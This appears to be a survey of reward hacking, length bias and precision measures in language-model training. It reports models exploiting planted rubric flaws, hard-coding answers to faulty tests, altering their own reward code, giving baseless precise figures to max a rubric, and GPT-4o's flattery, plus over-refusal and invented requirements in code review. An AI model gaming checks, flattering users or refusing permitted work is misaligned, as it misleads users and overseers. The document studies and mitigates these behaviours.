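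For the writing tests, Gallego added a few lines resembling internal scoring code to each rubric. According to these lines, any text containing a certain word, such as "exorbitant", would get the maximum score. Each of five models did 48 tasks. The table gives the share of answers that contained the word.

| Model | Original rubric | With a warning not to hack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
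| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The repair cut the average from 59 percent to 3.2 percent, while the warning alone cut it to about 42 percent. An LLM judge using the rubric without the planted lines rated the new answers at least as good as the old ones. Gallego also tested two coding agents on eight tasks each, with a planted note claiming that a benchmark rewarded some habit, such as ending every text with a question. The agents adopted the habit in 69 percent of cases on average before the repair and in none after it.

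These results probably make repair look easier than it is. The writing prompt told the models to maximise their score under the rubric, so a model that used the word was arguably following instructions. The planted code in Gallego's example was also marked as internal and not for release, and the repair step asked for a rubric to use with other language models. A model could have left the code out just to keep it private, without recognising it as a flaw. A useful test would be to have the model rewrite the rubric without first writing and criticising an answer.

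The planted flaws were also easy to spot, and Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler. The landlord's clarity score has no suspicious line that a model could delete. To repair it, the model would have to realise that shorter sentences stop helping at some point, and then find a better measure.

### Seeing a flaw and choosing to exploit it

A model may exploit a flawed score without recognising the flaw, or recognise the flaw and decide not to exploit it. In one of Gallego's coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 added two exclamation marks to a text in a video game because a planted note said that a benchmark was looking for them. When Gallego asked it to criticise what it had done, it wrote that it "fell into the trap anyway". This shows that it could identify the problem when asked, but not that it had seen it beforehand.

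A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) examines 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming problems with deliberately garbled tests, which an honest solution could not pass. In 42 transcripts the model passed by cheating, for example by writing in special answers for the faulty tests. Elsewhere it considered a workaround and rejected it, or accepted that the tests would fail. An LLM judge had labelled some passages as hacking when the model was only discussing a hack, so the researchers filtered these out before training one of their interventions on the rest. Counting how often a model mentions a loophole would therefore overstate how often it uses one.

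The researchers also examined the model's internal computations and found one pattern for passages in which it hacked and another for passages in which it declined, each measured against the rest of its reasoning. The two patterns had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Meek and colleagues suggest that both partly reflect the model reaching a decision. They then limited the model's internal activity along the direction that separates hacking from declining, which reduced hacking significantly with little loss of ability. Adding a list of principles against hacking to the prompt also worked well, though they expect prompts to become less reliable in very long tasks.

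Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested only whether a model could exploit a rubric. They showed Claude Opus 5 a rubric written by a language model and told it to get the highest score it could, whether or not the answer was honest. Each question asked for a conclusion that the supplied evidence couldn't support. One asked for a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. The rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero. Opus 5 answered "0.0%", a precise figure with no basis in the evidence, and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that no estimate was possible scored 36.

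Across 150 such questions, Opus 5 found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one for 8 to 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates depend heavily on the set-up of the model that checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only that set-up on 45 of the harder questions, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores the same, the rate rose from 33.3 percent to 75.6 percent with one alternative and to 66.7 percent with another. The researchers had told Opus 5 to exploit the rubrics, so the results don't indicate how often it would do so unprompted.

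### Training on tasks that state the score

Training can affect whether a model exploits a flaw. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used a training set of harmless tasks whose prompts state the grading method. Meek and colleagues cite it to support the concern that a model which learns to hack undetected may go on to misbehave in other ways. As a possible mechanism, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on harmless shortcuts may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that a habit of satisfying the evaluator could then carry over to tasks quite unlike the original ones.

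Gallego describes a related 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattery to changing its own rubric. The model then sometimes altered the code that computed its reward, which it had not been trained to do. Denison and colleagues designed the series to encourage gaming, so the experiment shows that a model that learns to game some tasks can go on to game others in new ways, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Researchers running any such experiment also need a comparison model trained on straightforward answers to the same tasks before they can attribute the new behaviour to the learned gaming, because training on a narrow set of tasks can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

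## Length in training: rewarded by accident, penalised on purpose

Language models are wordy partly because of training that developers intended to make them helpful. People comparing two answers chose the longer one slightly more often, reward models learned an exaggerated version of this preference, and language models learned to score highly on the reward models. Developers have since tried to remove the effect of length from the reward. Many now also penalise length, mostly so that reasoning uses less computation, and these penalties can make answers worse too.

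### From a slight preference to long answers

Human preference data can favour longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths for two widely used sets of comparisons. In a set of dialogues from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet models trained on these comparisons wrote answers about twice as long.

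Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, because they have room for more useful information. But length is easier to detect than usefulness, so a reward model can predict the preferred answer more often by favouring length even when it adds nothing useful.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B, a small model from early 2023, on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions, with human ratings), Stack (technical questions, with users' upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues, with automatically generated preferences). Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

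The researchers then sorted the answers into groups of similar length and checked whether training had raised the reward within each group, as it should have if it had mainly improved the content. Gains within groups made up only 2 percent of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers before and after training had few lengths in common. A variant that stayed closer to the starting model, and so had more overlap, gave 15 percent.

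Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content altogether. For an answer of n tokens and a target length L, the reward was

1 − |n/L − 1|

so an answer of exactly the target length scored 1 and an answer half as long scored 0.5. They also tried taking eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model, according to simulated raters built from OpenAI's models, with average lengths in brackets.

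| | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward model on all three. The simulated raters' preference for length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave even longer answers that did much worse. Training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for straying from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things in more detail. Without that penalty, the length-only reward produced longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but win rates fell to 53 and 51 percent.

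The obvious remedies worked poorly. When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. It seems to have learned mostly to score longer answers higher. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred the longer answers.

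### Length without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so there is no separate score from which a developer could subtract a length penalty. Park and colleagues worked out where the penalty should go instead. For each pair, DPO computes a margin that grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, and it trains less on pairs whose margin is already large. They add

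α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

to the margin. With α = 0.01, the value they used for some of the dialogue models, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival starts with a margin of 1, as if the model had partly learned the pair already. One that is 100 tokens shorter starts at −1. By the DPO formula, the second pair has about 2.7 times as much influence on the first step of training.

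The correction shortened answers considerably without significantly changing win rates at a given strength of training, even though the judge, GPT-4, is known to favour long answers. Stronger training usually lengthens answers, but strongly trained models with the correction wrote answers about as long as those of weakly trained models without it. Their win rates were nearly 20 percent higher on dialogues and nearly 15 percent higher on summaries.

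### Taking length out of the score

A judge's taste for length also distorts comparisons between finished models. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, among models of 13 billion weights, win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with reference answers, therefore reports a *length-controlled win rate*. The calculation has three steps:

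1. The judge compares the answers as usual.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer and how much longer it was than the reference.
3. The statistical model predicts the choices again with the difference in length set to zero.

Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.2 for the model's quality and 0.8 for its extra length. The ordinary win rate is then about 73 percent, and the length-controlled win rate is about 55 percent. Controlling for length makes it harder to climb the ranking by padding answers, but it can also remove credit for useful content in a longer answer.

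To change the model and not just its ranking, a developer has to correct the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains them to be as unrelated as possible. The length output captures the part of people's preferences that length predicts, and developers then train the language model using only the quality output.

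Both methods treat the relation between length and reward as a straight line. Zhao and colleagues instead fit a curve:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias.
2. They train a second, much smaller model to predict the reward from the length alone.
3. They train the reward model further on the human comparisons, while penalising any correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions. The two models take turns, so that the small one can pick up any bias that remains.

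They then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the new labels with DPO.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter one | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| Separate outputs (ODIN) | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
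| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve lowered the reward model's overall accuracy on the human comparisons from 70.1 to 69.8 percent, but the language model trained with it did better. A developer choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the reward model that produced the worse language model. People preferred the longer answer in 58 percent of the pairs, so a reward model can score above chance by measuring only length.

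The curve also helps explain why a fixed penalty is crude. Reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a per-token penalty large enough to cancel the bias among short answers is too large for long ones. But the small model captures anything that length predicts, including real usefulness, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer detailed answers.

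### Length bias in recent reward models

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both typically under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without padding.

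The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

The same reward model can favour longer answers on one task and shorter answers on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined the same five models on everyday requests from AlpacaEval. Three of the four newer models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same request, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. Some of this preference may be justified, since more detail often improves answers to everyday requests, unlike padding in arithmetic.

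Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that subtracts the general trend of reward with length. Across all requests pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n sampling compare answers to the *same* request, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The pooled trend partly reflects differences between requests, because some call for longer answers than others and also tend to get different scores. With one reward model picking the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5 percent to 67.9 percent after the correction.

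Fein and colleagues had proposed a correction that removes a length-related pattern from the reward model's internal computations. It did better on the same tests and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five models. The two papers share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Researchers still treat length bias as unsolved. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a new test made from human votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Showing this would require measuring other traits, such as confidence and flattery, in a model trained on the corrected reward.

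### The GPT-4o rollback

Training a model on users' approval can reward flattery as well as length. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version had done well in trials with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't measure flattery specifically, and the company released the update.

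### Penalising length on purpose

Most recent length penalties apply to the reasoning a model does before it answers, usually on problems whose answers a program can check. Users normally read only the final answer, so they lose nothing from shorter reasoning if the answer stays as good.

The simplest reward is

R = c − w × n

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and w is the weight on length. Suppose w is 0.005. A correct answer that takes 300 tokens scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong guess that takes 20 tokens scores −0.1. The guess wins. Being right is worth 1/w tokens, here 200, so a correct answer loses to any wrong one that is more than 200 tokens shorter.

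With w at 0.001, the correct answer scores 0.7 and the wrong one −0.02. But a model in training controls how much it writes, which changes its chance of being right without guaranteeing it. If 400 extra tokens would raise that chance from 20 to 50 percent, they add 0.3 to the expected correctness but incur a penalty of 0.4, so the model scores higher on average by guessing. On easy problems, a few tokens may be enough to make a correct answer nearly certain. Hard problems often need many tokens for a modest improvement, so the same penalty is most likely to favour guessing on those.

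*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a training run with w = 0.005 on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

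On GSM-Hard, a harder set, the average reward rose from −0.33 to −0.12 while accuracy fell from 15.3 to 8.1 percent. A model that wrote nothing would have scored 0, higher than either average. The run was a baseline for the rival method the paper proposes, so there was no reason to search for a better weight. The result shows that a fixed penalty with a badly chosen weight can reduce accuracy, but not that every fixed penalty must fail.

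### Why a smaller weight may not help

A common training method can cancel the effect of choosing a small w. *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. It rescales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. *LEAD* (2026) argues that adding correctness and length together before this rescaling causes structural problems.

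For example, suppose the model answers a very hard question four times, always wrongly, in 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. With w = 0.001, the rewards are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, they become about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If w were ten times smaller, the rewards and their standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, so the final numbers would be practically the same. Training therefore pushes the model to stop sooner on questions it never gets right, and lowering w barely weakens this effect.

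GRPO can also encourage length by accident. In its standard form, it divides the penalty for a wrong answer across the answer's tokens, so each token is penalised less when the answer is long. *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295 during further GRPO training with no reward for length, while correct ones stayed at 212. The increase was modest and measured on only 100 problems.

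### Penalties for correct answers only

A more careful design penalises length only in correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a correct answer scores 1 − w × n and a wrong one scores 0. As long as w × n stays below 1, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, however short the wrong one is. In the example with four wrong answers, all four would score 0, so training would not favour any of them.

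The model can still earn more reward on average from shorter attempts that are less likely to be right. Suppose it gets a question right 70 percent of the time with 50 tokens and 90 percent of the time with 400. With w = 0.001, the short attempt has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, and the long one 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the question's difficulty.

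One response is to vary the penalty with difficulty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) assumes that each task has a best length, beyond which more reasoning lowers accuracy. Its reward favours answers shorter than the best length on easy tasks and longer than it on difficult ones. This keeps the penalty from pushing the model to guess on hard problems, but it also rewards length again, so a model could earn more on difficult tasks by padding.

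Another approach is to vary the penalty within a single piece of reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several versions. A penalty on total length shortened reasoning by more than 56 percent on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 3.9 percent. A fixed penalty for every step severely hurt performance on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Dividing a total penalty equally among the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4 percent with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which divides the penalty unequally, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, about a quarter fewer.

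### A target length in the prompt

A developer can train a model to obey whatever length limit the prompt gives, instead of deciding during training how long the reasoning should be. *L1* (2025) rewards the model for both answering correctly and matching the requested length. One version has to hit the target exactly, and the other only has to stay below it. Under identical conditions, L1 scored up to 20 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than S1, an earlier method that forces reasoning to stop or continue. Although trained only on mathematics, L1 also kept to its length targets on logic and general-knowledge questions.

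A length target in the prompt lets the user, who may know more about the task, set the trade-off. They can ask for 500 tokens on a routine calculation and 4,000 on a proof. But they have to guess the difficulty in advance, and a model trained to hit an exact target will presumably pad its answer to an easy problem. The version with an upper limit avoids this padding.

*LACONIC* (2026) trains two 1.5-billion-parameter models under a length constraint. It reports better results than L1 and two other methods, with accuracy on mathematics mostly as high as the original models'. A constraint lets the developer set a token budget without having to decide how to weigh length against correctness.

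### Which tokens a model can spare

Whether a length penalty does harm depends on what the model cuts. *Re²* (2026) had a model answer each problem 128 times and found that its shorter attempts were more often correct, even on the same problem. But the longer attempts may be long because of early mistakes. In most of the wrong attempts, the first fifth of the reasoning had already considerably reduced the chance of success, and a model may write more as it tries to recover from a bad start. Cutting such an attempt short saves tokens without correcting the answer.

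*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports this reading. In ordinary samples from one reasoning model, longer reasoning tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.252). The relation almost vanished among pieces of reasoning that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out. Restating and elaborating never distinguished successful reasoning from unsuccessful reasoning, but checking a result did, at least for some models. A length penalty should therefore barely affect accuracy if it removes restatements, but may reduce it if it removes checks, and a token count can't show which was removed.

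Heavy penalties might also make reasoning harder to read, which may matter to people who monitor a model for errors or misconduct even if users don't mind. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts reasoning as more legible when it is shorter, repeats itself less and changes direction less often. By that measure, a length penalty improves legibility almost automatically. The paper's other test checks whether a weaker model can continue successfully from part of the reasoning. Reasoning compressed into private shorthand could do well on the first measure and fail this test, and accuracy figures alone would not reveal the problem.

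### Penalising the answer that users read

Penalties on the visible answer raise a different problem, because the reader loses whatever the model cuts. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to maximise a reward model's score minus a fixed penalty for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model had to supply an answer and state its confidence.

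| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 tokens | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The strongest penalty cut length by only a sixth, yet the model got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. The run without a penalty had neither effect, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked.

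Lamparth and colleagues think that penalising length shifted the optimisation pressure to confidence. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues also found this, and reported that their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer expressed doubt. Removing hedges therefore makes an answer shorter and raises its score. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which was much larger. Lack of room is also unlikely to explain the fall, since a trivia answer and a percentage take only a few words. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 41 percent figure runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It is good evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected harm, but gives little indication of how much to expect elsewhere.

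Penalising length can change traits other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a similar penalty began refusing requests out of excessive caution. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour agreement. In their own training runs, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answer when a user challenged it.

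*Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a gentler penalty. It gives each answer a correctness score between 0 and 1 and subtracts from it only if the answer is more than twice as long as a reference answer. The penalty rises steadily to a maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length. If the 23-word bleach answer were the reference, answers of up to 46 words would lose nothing and the 68-word answer would lose about 0.24. The 6-word answer would also go unpenalised for length, so the model would learn to include the warning only if answers without it scored lower on correctness.

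## Asking and training for precision

People who worry more about errors than about length often ask a model to be precise, and developers can train a model on a measure of precision. Precision can mean reporting only what is certain, giving exact figures, or making few false claims. Each can improve an answer up to a point, but each does a different kind of harm when taken too far.

### Reporting only what is certain

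Suppose a change to a program contains 20 bugs and a developer asks a model to review it. The model suspects 40 problems, 18 of which are real. It is certain of 5 of the 40, considers 10 likely and 10 possible, and only faintly suspects the other 15. The prompt affects how sure the model must be before it reports a problem.

| Problems reported | Number | Real bugs among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
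|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Certain or likely | 15 | 13 | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Certain, likely or possible | 25 | 17 | 68% | 85% | 0.76 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R with the same formula as ROUGE-L, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. A developer who gets all 40 reports and asks for more precision does well at first, because dropping the 15 faint suspicions loses only one bug. Cutting the list to the 5 certain problems raises precision to 100 percent but loses another 12 bugs.

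The best place to stop depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that a suspected bug is real, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a missed bug. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × m, and reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, so the model should report the problem if

p > a/(a + m)

The instruction "be precise" doesn't specify how bad a missed bug is compared with a false alarm, and what the model should report depends on that. If a missed bug is four times as bad, the model should report anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being real. That includes the "possible" problems, 4 in 10 of which are real, but not the faint suspicions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should report only the "likely" ones.

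False alarms can make code reviews less useful. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 3,109 proposed code changes. Developers accepted 45.2 percent of the changes that only AI agents had reviewed, against 68.4 percent of those that only people had reviewed. Of the rejected changes that only agents had reviewed, 60 percent had reviews with a signal-to-noise ratio below 30 percent. Noisy reviews may not have caused the rejections, since people may leave different kinds of changes to the agents, but the comparison helps to explain why developers ask for fewer comments.

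The bugs that a model identifies with most confidence may not be the serious ones. A misspelt label is easier to identify with confidence than a fault that appears only when two users save a file at the same moment. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, therefore also uses an F1 score in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one, a high-severity finding twice as much and a low-severity finding half as much. Suppose the 20 bugs include 2 critical, 4 high, 8 medium and 6 low. A model that reports both critical bugs and 3 of the high-severity ones has a weighted recall of 52 percent, while one that reports 5 low-severity bugs has 9 percent. Without the weights, both have a recall of 25 percent.

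### Conservative instructions in code review

Asking a model to report only serious problems can reduce recall more when the model follows instructions more faithfully. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, warns about phrases such as "only report high-severity issues" and "don't nitpick". The model may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor to report. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. According to gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post summarising Anthropic's advice on the previous model, asking Opus 4.7 both to find all issues and to report only severe ones could also reduce recall.

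Anthropic recommends asking the model to report every finding, with its confidence and an estimate of severity, and filtering the list in a separate step. For developers who need a single step, it recommends describing the threshold concretely. The guide's example asks for any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and allows the model to omit only matters of style or naming. These criteria leave much less to interpretation than the word "important". The guide gives no figures for the effect of either change.

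When CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tried Opus 4.8, critical findings fell from 35 to 29. The company suspects the same cause, that the model took conservative instructions literally. Its other results fit this explanation poorly. Major findings fell from 119 to 81, but minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, and a model suppressing low-severity findings should have reported fewer of those. The model may have been rating similar problems as less severe.

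Li and colleagues built a code-review tool that separates finding problems from filtering them, as Anthropic advises. One part writes comments, and another removes those that the changed code directly contradicts. They tested the tool on 200 real code changes, for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments. The tool scored 25.1 percent on a version of F1 with Opus 4.6, against 11.6 percent for the same model in Claude Code. It also chooses files by fixed rules and gives the model a special set of search tools, so the filter may account for only part of the gain.

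Prompts can also shift errors from one kind to another when a model has to approve or reject a whole program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compares simple and more complex review prompts. On one set of programming problems, the more complex prompt reduced the number of faulty programs the model approved from 4 to 0, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. Total mistakes therefore rose from 47 to 120. The model's unjustified objections included requirements that nobody had stated and excessive concern about unusual inputs. The paper concludes that developers should treat the prompt as a way to control a model's bias, which won't necessarily make it more accurate.

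### Exact answers without exact knowledge

A question can require an exact answer without using the word "precise". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday and doctoral dissertation title of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. The chatbot gave three different dates and three titles, all wrong. A question about a birthday presupposes that the model can give a date, much as the questions in Giskard's Phare tests presupposed events that never happened.

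A model that can't reliably give the exact date of an event may still give the right year. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer the question "When was Barack Obama born?", but standard tests compare an answer with references at only one level of detail. Yona's method samples several answers and returns the most specific answer consistent with them. If the samples give different days in 1961, the model answers "1961". When Yona accepted correct answers at any level of detail, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rarely mentioned subjects.

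Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measured how often a model's exact answer is wrong when a less exact version of it would be right. They asked four models when and where famous people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, got 38.4 percent of the dates right. When they removed the day and month from its answers, 74.5 percent were right. Many of its wrong answers therefore had the correct year, but a day or month that was wrong or that the reference date was not exact enough to confirm.

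Accuracy alone would be a poor guide to how exact a model should be, because a vague answer is easier to get right. The smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, got 13.8 percent of the dates right, but 87.1 percent when the researchers kept only the century, which is too vague for most people who ask when Einstein was born.

Ellinger and Groh therefore score a correct date by how much it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. If the answer leaves a range of w years, its value is

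ln(1000/w) / ln(1000 × 365)

so a correct day is worth 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A full date with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give the full date only if it has more than a 77 percent chance of being right. The threshold depends on the scoring, and Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that the value of detail varies with context. Someone filling in a form that asks for a date of birth can't use a year.

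In another test, the models were prompted to give the most specific answer that was reliable, a less specific one if the details were uncertain, and no answer if nothing was reliable. This clearly helped only the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, whose accuracy rose from 50.0 to 56.9 percent on dates and from 59.5 to 65.4 percent on places. The other three models' accuracy on dates changed by less than 1.5 points, and Ministral's on places fell from 44.1 to 36.6 percent.

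Training helped the smaller models more. For the dates and places, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed. They trained the model to give that value, or to say that it didn't know if the answers had too little in common. After training, 69.5 percent of Ministral's dates were right. Always giving just the year would have been more accurate, but the average score would have been only 0.15. The trained model, which could still give the full date when its samples agreed, averaged 0.30. However, a model can give the same false date in all 20 samples, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

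These experiments measure how exact models are by default, and none of them told a model to be more specific. Such an instruction would presumably cause more false precision when the model relies on memory. The instruction is much safer when the user supplies a document containing the exact figure, since the model can copy it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

To use factual precision as a reward, developers need a way to check answers to open questions automatically. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the approach behind FActScore, from 2023, and VeriScore, from 2024:

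1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A program searches for documents relevant to each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the documents support the claim.

The precision score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. VeriScore uses Google Search, not just Wikipedia, and focuses on verifiable claims. Given the sentence "The Forth Bridge is a magnificent cantilever bridge that opened in 1890", it should extract the claims that the bridge is a cantilever bridge and that it opened in 1890, but not the claim that it is magnificent.

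Checking an answer's claims takes far more work than counting its words. VeriScore needed about two minutes per answer until Chen and colleagues rewrote it to check many claims at once, which reduced the time to under five seconds. VeriScore can also count a true claim against an answer if the search finds no evidence for it, which is presumably more likely with obscure subjects.

The score also gives every claim the same weight and ignores whatever is missing. The 6-word answer about bleach would get a perfect score.

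A model can raise its precision by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe ones. Suppose an answer contains 6 true claims and 4 false ones, for a precision of 60 percent. If the model deletes the 4 false claims, precision rises to 100 percent and the reader is better off. If it leaves them in and adds 10 true but irrelevant claims, precision rises to 80 percent, but the reader gets a longer answer with the same 4 errors.

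### Training on factual precision

Chen and colleagues use a slightly altered formula for precision, in which F is the number of supported claims and T is the total:

F/(T + 1)

The extra 1 avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also lowers the score of very short answers, so one true claim out of one scores only 0.5. The formula can still give a higher score to a short, safe answer than to a detailed one. An answer with 9 true claims out of 9 scores 0.90, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.88. Someone who wants a full biography may well prefer the second answer, despite its 5 errors.

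To encourage detail, the researchers add λ × ln(1 + F) to the score, where λ sets the size of the bonus. They tried two values of λ. At 0.01, the answer with 9 claims still scores slightly higher, at 0.923 to 0.921. At 0.1, the answer with 50 claims scores higher, at 1.27 to 1.13. The ranking flips at a λ of about 0.012, so a small change in λ can reverse which answer the training favours.

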